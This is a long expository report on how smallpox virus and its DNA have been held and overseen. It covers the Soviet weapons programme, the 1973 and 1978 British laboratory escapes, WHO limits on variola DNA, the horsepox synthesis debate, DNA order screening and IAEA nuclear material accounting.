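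Accounts of the programme often begin with a smallpox outbreak in 1971 in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Kazakhstan. Zilinskas, who dates it to 1972, says the virus escaped from a weapons test on an island and infected a scientist on a passing research ship, who carried it home. Atlas and Clover are more careful in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*. They consider it unquestionable that the Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon, but ask for further investigation into the outbreak's origin. Even if the test caused the outbreak, the Soviet Union broke no rule on custody, because the WHO had not yet asked anyone to give up variola and the treaty against biological weapons was not in force.

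### Why the WHO could not have found it

WHO inspectors checked the safety and security of the authorized repository, and the WHO kept a list of its samples. Neither could reveal a weapons programme at Zagorsk or Koltsovo. The inspectors had no right to enter a laboratory that had not declared variola, and the list covered only what the Moscow institute had reported. The armed forces had made a smallpox weapon years before the WHO gathered the declared stocks into two places. They did not need samples from the authorized collection, so even a perfect audit in Moscow would have found nothing missing.

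The Soviet state had a second supply, which it never declared, so "diversion" is not quite the right word for what happened. A custodian state can keep its declared stock in order and misuse the same material elsewhere, and a good record at the repository is no evidence against this. That record may even help the state by making it look like a responsible custodian.

The officials who dealt with the WHO may not have lied, either. By Gorbachev's time, only four people at the top of the Soviet government knew the full story, according to Wellerstein's notes on Leitenberg's talk. An inspector could therefore have interviewed an honest laboratory director in Moscow without learning about the programme.

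The WHO still depends on its hosts for information about anything outside the repository. After an explosion in another part of VECTOR in 2019, the management assured the WHO that the smallpox collection was unaffected, and the WHO saw no need to visit, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened after an explosion at a Russian disease research lab* (2019).

The obvious place to provide for searches for secret weapons was the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons, since such searches were never the WHO's job. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. But it has no inspectorate and no provisions for verification. As CISSM points out, the Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspection at the time, and it did not accept any until the arms agreements of 1986 and 1987.

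The lack of inspectors also allowed the Soviet Union to believe that the United States had kept its biological weapons programme after renouncing such weapons in 1969. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the programme was continuing in secret. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence had added to the suspicion in the 1960s by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a vigorous programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think such deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production. Zilinskas suspects that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended but did not pass this on. Inspections would have made it harder for them to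 sustain belief in an American threat.

Inspection rights alone might not have exposed the smallpox work, because visits were much better at confirming a defector's story than at uncovering a programme no one had reported. The visitors in 1991 knew where to go and which answers were false because Pasechnik had worked there and told them what he knew. Kelly concluded that without a full declaration from the host, visitors need intelligence to judge what officials say. He also doubted that any existing inspection procedure could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

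The secret programme also damaged the effort to destroy the declared virus. A WHO expert committee voted unanimously in 1994 to recommend destruction, and the United States at first agreed. A year later American government advisers still favoured eventual destruction, but wanted to wait for research on drugs and vaccines because someone might use unregistered stocks for terrorism or war. McFadden describes "escalating waves of mistrust and suspicion" after the Soviet programme came to light, and says scientists and officials then split into camps for and against destruction. By January 1999 only five of the WHO committee's nine members wanted to destroy the virus at once. Two wanted another review in five years, and two wanted to keep it indefinitely.

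Governments negotiated a verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Kelly counts the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits among the causes. Rissanen recounts in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002) that at a review conference in December 2001, less than two hours before the scheduled close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference then adjourned for a year. Dando and Whitby (2024) wrote that an effective treaty would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they did not expect them soon.

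## Accidents and forgotten vials at smallpox laboratories

Apart from the Soviet weapons program, the known failures in keeping variola secure were accidents or oversights, mostly in laboratories that worked with the virus openly. Virus escaped from two British laboratories in the 1970s, and three people died. Live virus turned up in an American cold room in 2014, decades after the WHO had asked for all such stocks. An explosion at VECTOR in 2019 and a freezer failure at CDC in 2021 caused no reported release of virus.

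### London, 1973

In March 1973 a 23-year-old technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox from her work. She was admitted to St Mary's Hospital on 16 March, according to Hansard (1973), the official record of the UK Parliament. Her doctors suspected meningitis or glandular fever, put her in an open ward, and did not suspect smallpox for a week. By then she had infected Thomas Hurley and his wife, who were visiting another patient, and both died.

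A committee of inquiry under P. J. Cox, a barrister, blamed inadequate safety precautions at the School and criticized the response to the outbreak. According to a minister's summary in Hansard (1974), 12 days passed between the provisional diagnosis and the tracing of the Hurleys as contacts.

Until then British laboratories had been responsible for their own safety, and the government had no complete list of those holding dangerous microbes. The London outbreak showed that self-regulation was not enough. The health department sent laboratories an interim safety code in June 1973. A working party then surveyed them by questionnaire, found 19 establishments with smallpox virus and wrote a stricter code. On its advice the government set up the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, a panel of experts to judge whether each laboratory was fit for its work. The panel first met in November 1975,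 and laboratories took part voluntarily.

### Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox on 11 August 1978. One doctor mistook her rash for a drug reaction. She entered hospital on 24 August and died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease from her and recovered. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory where Henry Bedson, a leading smallpox virologist, ran research partly funded by the WHO. Bedson took his own life while she was ill.

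The government's inquiry reported that December, but legal proceedings delayed publication until 1980. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) concluded that the virus had certainly come from Bedson's laboratory. No case of smallpox had been known anywhere since October 1977. Keith Dumbell compared the virus from Parker with the laboratory's strains and could not tell it apart from one called Abid, which came from a three-year-old boy in Pakistan. Bedson's staff had worked with Abid on 24 and 25 July, and Parker probably caught it that week.

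How the virus got upstairs is much less certain. The laboratory had a small inner room for smallpox and a larger outer room for animal viruses. A pipe duct with ill-fitting panels at both ends ran from the outer room to a room above. Parker went to that upstairs room several times a day to use the telephone, and on 25 July she placed an unusually large number of supply orders. When investigators released a tracer in the laboratory, some of it came out beside the telephone.

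The tracer test depended on the door to the inner room being open. When the door was shut and the fan in the room's safety cabinet was running, air flowed into the room. Shooter replied that during smallpox work staff went in and out to use a centrifuge and incubators without changing their gowns or gloves. They also drew fluid off infected cultures on an open bench, because the cabinet was too small. Some experts still doubted that laboratory work could put enough virus into the air to infect anyone, and the inquiry knew of no proven case. The closest parallel was a 1970 outbreak in a German hospital, where a smallpox patient on the ground floor infected people on the two floors above.

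A person may have carried the virus instead. One member of Bedson's department visited the outer room most days, left without washing, and consulted Parker once or twice in the last week of July. The inquiry preferred the duct because it would explain why only Parker fell ill. That isn't decisive, since the visitor had gone to see Parker in particular, which could also explain it.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university, and the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university said the dismissal cleared it and that much of the inquiry's assessment was wrong. In a foreword to the report, the minister responsible wrote that the way the infection occurred "remained unexplained". The laboratory is still by far the most plausible source, because it was handling a matching strain one floor below Parker at the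 right time.

### What the overseers of the Birmingham laboratory knew

The evidence about who knew what beforehand is firmer, because much of it comes from letters and inspection records written before anyone fell ill.

| Who | What they knew before the outbreak | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group, 1976 | The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing room, all of which the stricter code called for | Recommended approval, asked to hear of significant changes, and did not inspect again |
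| WHO, 1977–78 | The building and some working practices fell short of WHO standards | Asked for better technique, let work continue to the end of 1978, and did not pass its inspectors' findings to the health department or the university |
| Bedson | The building did not meet WHO standards, and he was spending little time in the laboratory | Accepted some of the WHO's requests, disputed others, and did not tell the advisory group about the inspection |
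| University | Staff elsewhere in the building were supposed to be offered vaccination | Decided in 1973 to offer it, but did not keep it up |

The advisory group's inspector stayed for half a day, saw no smallpox work in progress and did not notice the duct panel in the smallpox room. Nobody mentioned that in 1966 a photographer in the same studio had probably been the first of 73 people to catch a mild form of smallpox. The group knew the laboratory fell short of the code but used its discretion to approve it, partly because Bedson, who was a member of the group, had a reputation for care.

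Bedson then became head of his department and left the smallpox work to a research student and a technician. The student told the inquiry that Bedson had never supervised her work with live smallpox virus. In May 1978 the laboratory received 22 more strains from Dumbell, and the work increased, perhaps tenfold. Nobody told the advisory group, although its approval required fresh clearance for significant changes in staff or work.

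WHO inspectors saw the laboratory in operation on 4 May 1978 and reported "considerable reservations", but they too missed the ducts and the worst of the working practices. Three weeks earlier, the WHO had assured Bedson by letter that "the expected benefit of your work far exceeds the minimal risk". In a letter dated 1 August, it passed on an inspector's opinion that the laboratory should meet the standard or stop variola work as soon as possible. Bedson was on holiday and did not receive the letter until 24 August. That night he examined fluid from Parker's blisters under an electron microscope and saw particles typical of a pox virus.

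Parker had probably already caught the virus by 1 August, so faster post would not have saved her. A recent vaccination probably would have protected her, however the virus reached her. Shooter notes that vaccination nearly always gives complete protection for two years, but Parker was last vaccinated in 1966. The interim code of 1973 had recommended offering regular vaccination to everyone in a building with a smallpox laboratory. Bedson vaccinated his own department meticulously, but the programme did not cover Parker's.

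The system of approval and inspection that Britain had built after the London outbreak failed in Birmingham because the advisory group approved the laboratory on one day in 1976 and had no means of noticing later changes there. The inquiry recommended compulsory notification, annual reviews, a checklist for inspectors and interviews with the staff who handle the virus. It also warned against relying on skill and good behaviour in place of physical barriers. The Birmingham laboratory closed at once. The inquiry wanted Britain's last smallpox laboratory moved out of crowded London, and *Post-Eradication Operations* records that Dumbell did his later variola work in a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, in the English countryside.

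### Virus that was not on the list

On 1 July 2014, US government staff found six vials labelled variola in a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), near Washington. The room belonged to a Food and Drug Administration laboratory that had been part of the NIH until 1972, and the vials seemed to date from the 1950s. The CDC took them to Atlanta, found variola DNA in all six and grew live virus from two. The vials were intact and nobody fell ill, so no virus escaped. The CDC destroyed them in front of WHO observers in February 2015. Federal laboratories also searched their stores for other forgotten samples.

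The NIH discovery showed that a country can intend to comply with the WHO's request, and even host one of the two repositories, without knowing everything in its own cold rooms. The paper record was wrong for more than 30 years and was corrected only after people opened the boxes.

A label can also be wrong because scientists misidentified the virus. In the 1960s and 1970s, laboratories in the Netherlands and Moscow reported finding "whitepox" viruses in animal tissue. The findings worried smallpox experts, because an animal virus so close to variola might start infecting people. DNA studies by Dumbell and by Joseph Esposito at CDC later showed that every whitepox strain was variola, probably from laboratory contamination. Until then, a director whose freezer held only whitepox could have honestly told the WHO that it contained no smallpox virus.

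Birmingham's freezer stored smallpox alongside other viruses that staff took away for use elsewhere in the department, and nobody routinely disinfected the outside of the containers. The inquiry thought someone could have carried smallpox out by taking a tube of it by mistake, or by taking a tube of another virus that had smallpox on its surface, but it found no evidence that anyone had.

Record-keeping at the authorized repositories is far better. The electronic inventory that WHO inspectors praised in Atlanta in 2017 restricts access and automatically logs changes, but it can only track vials that someone has entered. The 1999 count listed roughly 450 samples. According to WHO, CDC had 360 non-identical isolates in 2021 and had used up about 70 others in research. The remaining difference of roughly 20 is no sign of theft and may only reflect rounding or a different way of counting duplicates,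 but an outsider could not reconcile the accounts from the published totals.

Genetic sequencing offers a stronger check on what a vial contains. In 2021, VECTOR still had to sequence 88 isolates from its collection of 120 strains, and CDC had 15 left. Until the laboratories finish, they must rely on older tests and labels to identify those samples. Even complete sequencing would confirm the contents of only the listed vials, and would not reveal forgotten ones stored elsewhere.

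### Breakdowns without a release

On 16 September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded during repairs to a VECTOR building, starting a fire and burning a worker. VECTOR said that nobody was handling dangerous microbes in that part of the building and that no virus escaped.

The accident tested the WHO's ability to check on a repository between scheduled visits. VECTOR's management said the collection was unharmed, and the WHO accepted this without a visit. The assurance was probably true, since the explosion was some way from the virus and no illness followed. But the explosion came during the long gap in VECTOR's inspections, so for four years international confidence in the collection's safety depended on VECTOR's own statements.

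In April 2021 one of CDC's two long-term stores for variola failed, and staff moved the samples to another freezer. They returned the samples on 2 August, after the repair. WHO says the move followed established protocols and that CDC informed it in writing. WHO does not give a cause for the failure or mention any release, infection or missing sample. In 2017 its inspectors had left open a finding about CDC's unfinished maintenance programme, but nothing connects that finding to the freezer failure.

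A custodian must account for its samples wherever they are. A broken freezer forces people to handle vials that normally stay put, which makes a vial more likely to be lost or stolen. CDC notified the WHO of the move in writing, but the next inspection was in May 2022, nine months after the samples had been returned, so inspectors could check the paperwork but not watch the transfer.

### Fewer laboratories, larger losses

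The argument for having few sites is partly arithmetic. If each laboratory has the same chance p of an escape in a year, N laboratories will average N × p escapes a year. Going from the 75 known laboratories of 1975 to two would cut that average by about 97 per cent. No case of smallpox is known to have occurred since Birmingham, which fits the argument.

The calculation is crude, because p also changed. The two repositories have much better containment than Bedson's laboratory had, and they seem to handle the virus less. CDC's 2021 report to the variola committee lists 28 uses of live variola, whereas Birmingham staff sometimes worked through 90 dishes of infected cells in a single session. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from closing laboratories rather than running the remaining ones better.

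Closing laboratories also carried a risk. Bedson had to stop smallpox work by the end of 1978 because the WHO was reducing the number of sites. The inquiry found a sense of urgency to finish before the deadline, and the strain that killed Parker arrived during that rush. The WHO had treated the approaching closure as a reason to tolerate a substandard building for a few more months, but the laboratory was busier than ever during that time.

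The main objection to having only two sites is that each becomes hard to replace. Between 1980 and 1984 the Atlanta and Moscow laboratories tested 16,650 specimens, mostly blood samples from surveys for monkeypox. They also handled requests from 28 other countries about suspected smallpox. If either had lost its building or its experienced staff, the other would have had to do all of this work. South Africa was reluctant to give up its virus because it similarly feared being unable to diagnose smallpox.

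Smallpox expertise also becomes scarce among overseers. Four of the six members of the Birmingham inquiry belonged to the advisory group whose decision they were judging. They still criticized that decision sharply, but a country with more smallpox specialists could have chosen a more independent panel.

Keeping material in fewer places also means that a single breakdown can destroy more of it. The WHO learned this with its reserve of smallpox vaccine, which it kept in Geneva and New Delhi. The New Delhi store could not hold its temperature, and heavy rain flooded it and ruined the liquid for diluting the vaccine. In 1984 the WHO moved everything to Geneva, then decided to divide the stock between Geneva and Lausanne, 60 kilometres away. CDC takes the same precaution on a smaller scale by keeping variola in two stores. A second freezer protects the collection if the first fails, but helps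 little if the whole institution has to close.

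## WHO limits on holding and making smallpox DNA

The WHO's custody of smallpox at first covered vials of live virus, and since the 1990s it has also covered the virus's DNA. The virus's complete DNA, or genome, carries its genes in a long string of chemical units called base pairs. Fragments of the genome are harmless and can replace live virus in diagnosis, as they did for South Africa. Scientists can also read the order of the base pairs and publish it as text. Unlike a tube of DNA, which a custodian can lock up, the text can't be recalled once other people have downloaded it.

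### Publishing the genome

Scientists sequenced variola because the WHO planned to destroy it. The WHO's orthopoxvirus committee, which recommended destruction in 1986, had chosen copied DNA as the archive. *40 Years without Smallpox* explains that WHO advisers also wanted the genome sequenced so that information about the virus would outlast the collections. In 1990 the committee again favoured destruction, but only after sequencing and copying had progressed satisfactorily.

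The first complete smallpox genome was published in 1993. The Institute of Medicine reported that by the end of 1998 researchers had sequenced one strain completely and two more almost completely, with CDC and VECTOR doing most of the work.

In 1996 the World Health Assembly agreed to the destruction of live virus, intact viral DNA and patient specimens. That would have left all of this information intact. The orthopoxvirus committee had deliberately exempted copied DNA fragments, which were supposed to preserve the virus for science in a harmless form. That made sense while nobody could turn a published sequence back into a virus. Once companies began making DNA to order, destruction became less final, because the virus might be rebuilt from the record that was meant to make destruction acceptable.

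### The rules from 1994 to the present

Under rules the orthopoxvirus committee issued in 1994, the two repositories stored the copied fragments of variola DNA, identified each one by its sequence and kept a register. Other laboratories could request fragments but could not pass them on, and none could hold more than 20 per cent of the genome at a time. They also had to agree not to insert variola DNA into vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, or into its relatives.

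These rules assumed that a laboratory wanting variola DNA would get it from a repository. By November 2003 that was no longer a safe assumption, and the variola committee considered a new set of proposals. Its WHO meeting report shows how far they departed from the 1994 rules:

| Subject | 1994 rules | Proposals in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the genome another laboratory may hold | At most 20% | At most 20% |
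| Obtaining DNA | Request it from a repository | Request it from a repository, with WHO permission for pieces longer than 500 base pairs |
| Passing DNA on | Forbidden | Allowed for pieces of up to 500 base pairs, for use in diagnostic kits |
| Making DNA | No rule listed | WHO approval needed for pieces longer than 500 base pairs |
| Inserting variola genes into related viruses | Forbidden | One gene at a time, after a risk analysis |

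The exception for short pieces was meant to let hospitals get the positive controls that diagnostic kits need, which are known samples that show the test is working. Few hospitals could get one if WHO had to approve every transfer. Five hundred base pairs is well under 1 per cent of the smallpox genome.

The committee accepted the limits on holding and making DNA, with one member dissenting. Inserting variola genes into related viruses was more contentious. The subcommittee that drafted the proposals wanted evidence that the added gene would be unlikely to change how the receiving virus behaved, and wanted the scientists to be recently vaccinated against smallpox. Some committee members said the question was beyond the subcommittee's expertise, and the committee sent it to other WHO bodies to settle.

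The committee had already had trouble enforcing its advice on such viruses. At an earlier meeting, it had recommended that CDC destroy two hybrids of variola and animal poxviruses. CDC still had them in 2003, so the committee repeated the request, again with one dissent. It said that CDC could first prepare DNA from the hybrids for the archive. Most members still seem to have thought that storing a dangerous virus as DNA was safe.

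When the proposals became public a year later, some researchers found them too permissive. Miller reported that laboratories around the world would be able to work with up to 20 per cent of the genome, but the 1994 rules had already set that ceiling. The larger change was that the WHO was considering whether to allow gene transfers it had previously ruled out.

The most recent revision dates from the variola committee's meeting in January 2016. WHO told that year's Assembly that anyone who wants to express a variola gene (make a cell or another virus produce what the gene encodes) must now ask the WHO secretariat for permission. WHO's *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017), a web page updated in June 2021, still refers to this revision and mentions no later one.

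The February 2018 review *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* summarizes the restrictions then in force. The WHO absolutely prohibits re-creating variola and prohibits any genetic engineering of it. No laboratory outside the two repositories may hold more than 20 per cent of the genome. No one may bring variola DNA into a laboratory that holds another live orthopoxvirus, the group that includes variola, vaccinia and monkeypox virus.

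The ban on keeping variola DNA alongside related live viruses is, in principle, the easiest of these restrictions to check. An inspector would need to know only what is in the building, whereas judging a proposed gene transfer requires predicting how an altered virus will behave. But WHO inspectors visit only Atlanta and Koltsovo. Everywhere else, compliance depends on national regulators and the laboratories.

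### The 2015 consultation

In 2014 the Assembly asked the WHO what synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material, meant for smallpox. In 2015 the WHO consulted a scientific working group, which met in April to assess the technology, and an independent advisory group, which met in June to consider the consequences for public health.

The scientists concluded that re-creating variola had become possible and that the falling cost of DNA was putting it within reach of more people, including some with malicious intent. They thought accidental re-creation was very unlikely, because the work would take deliberate and sustained effort. They wrote that from then on "the risk of smallpox re-emerging can never be fully eradicated", and added that a person trying to make the virus might not know or care about the WHO's rules. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health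 Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) concludes that destroying the virus stocks, a step long debated, would therefore no longer be irrevocable.

The advisory group considered four hypothetical outbreaks: one in a remote area of a poor country, one in a crowded city, one after a laboratory accident, and one in which people infected themselves with synthetic virus. The WHO told the group not to estimate how likely any of these was, so the group's conclusion that the risk of smallpox had grown is an informed judgement without a probability. The group had better support for its list of what countries lacked, such as doctors who could recognize the disease and local laboratories that could test for it.

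Both sides of the debate over destroying the smallpox stocks cited advances in DNA synthesis. In 2010 Third World Network argued that these advances made it more urgent for the stocks to be destroyed and for the Assembly to add restrictions. In 2014 Inger Damon of CDC and two colleagues argued that researchers needed the live virus for longer to improve vaccines because someone could now re-create variola, according to The Scientist.

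The consultation led to the January 2016 revision of the DNA rules. The variola committee also decided that its mandate was broad enough to cover synthetic biology and said it would welcome members who knew the field. It saw no reason to allow live variola at more than two sites, but it wanted more laboratories to be able to diagnose smallpox without the live virus. Expanding that capacity tends to increase demand for DNA fragments.

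### From recommendation to law

The WHO's DNA rules are recommendations, and a scientist who ignores them breaks no law unless a national government has adopted them. The 2015 advisory group called for stronger national regulation. In 2016 the variola committee "strongly recommended" that member states adopt the revised text in their biosafety regulations, which suggests that most had not yet done so. After the mpox outbreak of 2022, the secretariat was still reminding governments to put the guidelines into national legislation.

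Possessing variola is a crime in Canada, and a few countries set tighter limits than the WHO on the length of variola DNA that a laboratory may keep. A 2004 US law forbids knowingly making, acquiring or possessing variola (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018, *Policy Case Study*). Its definition of the virus includes any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that contains more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor.

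The WHO figure measures how much of variola's genome a laboratory has, while the American figure measures how closely a virus resembles variola, which a court may have to decide. Most poxviruses that researchers study share more than 85 per cent of their sequence with variola, so scientists who worked with much milder relatives feared prosecution under the law. A similarity threshold can cover a re-created or altered virus that a list of names would miss, but it may also cover ordinary vaccine research.

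### The horsepox case

In November 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told the variola committee that his laboratory had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of variola that scientists believe is extinct. Evans had been a member of the committee since at least 2003. The public learned of the work in March 2017, when Tonix, an American company that hoped to develop the virus as a smallpox vaccine, announced its partnership with Evans. A journal published the research in 2018.

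Evans did not need the committee's approval, because the WHO's rules apply to variola and he was working with a different virus. The committee heard about the experiment only after it had succeeded, so it could consider what the result meant for smallpox but not whether the experiment should be attempted.

Canada was responsible for overseeing the experiment itself. According to the published paper, Evans approached the Canadian authorities for approval. Under a law that came fully into force in December 2015, laboratories there need a licence to work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group, and people with access to the most dangerous ones need a security clearance. Each institution must also submit a plan for handling dual-use research, which is work that others could use to cause harm, and the University of Alberta had done so. Federal officials check that institutions follow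 their plans, but each institution has to identify the risk of misuse in its own projects.

Berger and colleagues asked what would have happened if the horsepox project had taken place in the United States. American dual-use policy, written to prevent misuse, covered 15 named pathogens, including smallpox but not horsepox, so it would not have applied. A university biosafety committee would probably still have reviewed the project, because federal guidelines cover synthetic genetic material. That review would have been mainly to protect staff and the public from an accident. The federal guidelines bind institutions that take federal research money and are voluntary for others.

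The purpose of the work was also unclear. Evans told the WHO that he wanted to show the work was feasible, but other public accounts presented the virus as a candidate vaccine. The difference matters to a reviewer because a safer vaccine could justify some risk, while a demonstration mainly provides knowledge that others might misuse. There was a commercial motive too, because under a 2016 American law, a company that wins approval for a product against a threat such as smallpox receives a voucher that speeds review of another drug and can be sold.

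Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, made the fullest case against the project. He found the scientific argument for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business argument weaker, and objected that a private company had sponsored the research without suitable oversight. In *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017), he worried less about horsepox itself than about laboratories routinely making related viruses for vaccines and medicine, which would give many more people the skills to make variola. *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's response to the publication, argued that government oversight was lagging and that funders, researchers and publishers also had to take responsibility.

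The horsepox researchers answered their critics in October 2018 in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They argued that the danger lies in the pathogens and that many countries already control those by law, citing Canada's ban on possessing variola, the WHO's 20 per cent limit and the stricter limits in some countries. They thought the bigger problem was education, since most biologists had never heard of the WHO's guidelines on variola.

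Their point about the law is fair, because nobody could lawfully repeat the work with variola in Canada. But a ban on possession can be enforced only once the authorities discover the virus, and a virus made from scratch appears in no inventory. The admission that the people governed by existing rules don't know about them also weakens the claim that those rules are adequate. Koblentz's warning is a forecast about how skills will spread, and the horsepox experiment alone cannot confirm it.

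Experts also disagreed about how much expertise such work demands. In 2015, the WHO's scientists thought people with fairly ordinary laboratory training could do it. Berger and colleagues, who examined an actual case, emphasized that Evans's laboratory had years of experience that many people who might want to copy its work lack. They also judged that horsepox might be no more dangerous than vaccinia. If they are right about the expertise, overseeing a few experienced poxvirus laboratories would cover much of the risk for now, but it would cover less each year if Koblentz's forecast comes true.

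### Checking orders for DNA

The WHO's scientists suggested in 2015 that the organization give DNA companies guidance on screening their orders. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The US government had published screening guidance in 2010, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had similar standards for its members. Both drew largely on an official US list of dangerous agents that includes variola.

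As of 2018 the American guidance was voluntary. If an order resembled variola, a company following the guidance might ask questions, refuse to supply the DNA or contact the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Berger and colleagues thought that a horsepox order could raise an alarm because many of the two viruses' genes are similar. They also thought the company might fill the order once the customer had shown that the work was legitimate. Evans's positions as a professor at a licensed university and an adviser to the WHO would have strongly reassured a company.

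Screening therefore works best against buyers who cannot justify their orders, and someone else must decide whether a respectable laboratory should do an experiment. The horsepox researchers considered the companies' system effective, but acknowledged that laboratories were increasingly able to make DNA themselves, which bypasses the companies' screening.

### What a limit on fragments can do

The 20 per cent limit has remained through every revision since 1994, but the reason for it has changed. At first it controlled supply, because the repositories distributed the DNA and could stop when a laboratory reached its share. The register and the ban on passing fragments along kept the count accurate. Now that the sequence is public and other suppliers can provide DNA, a refusal from Atlanta or Koltsovo no longer keeps a determined person from obtaining it. Similarly, guarding one company's AI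 model does not stop another developer from training its own.

The limit still helps with people who intend to obey it. A diagnostics laboratory can study the genes it needs without building up a collection that someone could misuse, and a university safety officer has a definite figure to enforce. The limit also makes violations easier to establish, because a regulator who found most of the variola genome in an ordinary laboratory would not have to prove what the owner meant to do with it. The IAEA gains a similar advantage by counting the removal of nuclear material for unknown purposes as diversion.

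That advantage depends on someone checking for breaches. IAEA inspectors visit the places where states declare nuclear material, but no international body inspects laboratories for variola DNA. A breach would probably be discovered through a national inspection, a suspicious order or a colleague's report, and it might carry no penalty in countries that have not adopted the rules.

The WHO has not tried to withdraw the published variola sequences. Its variola committee has recommended making genome sequences public, and in 2021 it discussed the benefits of sharing the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to the WHO overview of the meeting, scientists in one country reconstructed that virus from its published sequence before their country had reported any cases. The committee saw this as an example of how synthetic biology can speed up preparation for an outbreak. Easy access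 is less useful for smallpox because nobody is catching it, and any release of the virus would be a catastrophe. But the variola sequences have been public for decades, and the WHO can now restrict only what people do with them.

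## How the IAEA accounts for fissile material

The IAEA can track fissile material more closely than the WHO can track smallpox DNA, because nearly every government has agreed to report its nuclear material and let inspectors measure it. The 1972 model agreement states the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes this objective and examines whether the agency can achieve it. The IAEA's advisers had to decide how much material is significant and how quickly its diversion must be detected, and critics still dispute their answers.

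### Who is covered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including any that the state has failed to declare. A government that hides plutonium is therefore in breach even if its declared stock is fully accounted for, whereas the WHO had no comparable authority over the Soviet army's smallpox.

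Comprehensive agreements still leave some material out. Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they do not cover ore in a mine. A state can also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as fuel for submarines. It must first promise not to make explosives with the material and agree on an arrangement with the IAEA. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency was still consulting states that plan nuclear-powered navies about how such arrangements would work.

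States with little or no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, which simplifies the procedures. In 2005 the IAEA's board judged the original 1974 text a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the old text.

The five weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements. Each state gives the IAEA a list of facilities, the agency selects some of them, and the state may later withdraw material under the terms of the agreement. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, counts a total of ten selected facilities across the five countries for 2024. These checks cannot establish how much fissile material the five states have in total. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have a third kind of agreement, limited to particular facilities, materials or equipment.

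In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the agency's latest annual statement. The states fall into these groups:

| Agreement | States | The IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an additional protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
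| Comprehensive, with an additional protocol | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the search for undeclared material continues |
| Comprehensive only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, with the old small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Comprehensive (Iran) | 1 | None for material previously declared at several facilities |
| Limited to particular items | 3 | The items covered stayed in peaceful use |
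| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material at the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |

An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, and the IAEA draws its strongest conclusion only for states that have one. At the end of 2025, three parties to the treaty had not brought a comprehensive agreement into force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which should leave one.

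### Drawing up the balance

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into material balance areas to account for its nuclear material. Staff must be able to measure all the material that enters or leaves an area, and all the material inside it when they take stock. A balance covers the time between two stocktakings, usually about a year.

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Its balance for one year might look like this:

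| Step | Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declared opening stock, from the last stocktaking | 500 |
| 2 | Add receipts | +300 |
| 3 | Subtract shipments and measured waste | −280 |
| 4 | Book stock, the amount that should be there | 520 |
| 5 | Measured closing stock | 518 |
| 6 | Material unaccounted for | 2 |

The IAEA writes the calculation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where MUF is the material unaccounted for, PB the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing stock. A positive result means that some material seems to have gone missing. A negative one means that the plant seems to have gained some.

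If the area contains only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other figure points to a clerical mistake or a missing item. With powders and liquids, the result is almost never exactly zero, even when no material has been diverted, because scales and chemical tests have small errors and some material lodges in the pipes. The operator, the national authority and the IAEA each compare the result with its standard error, which is the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement errors alone would produce. If the standard error in the example were 3 kilograms, a discrepancy of 2 kilograms would be unremarkable, but one of 12 would need an explanation.

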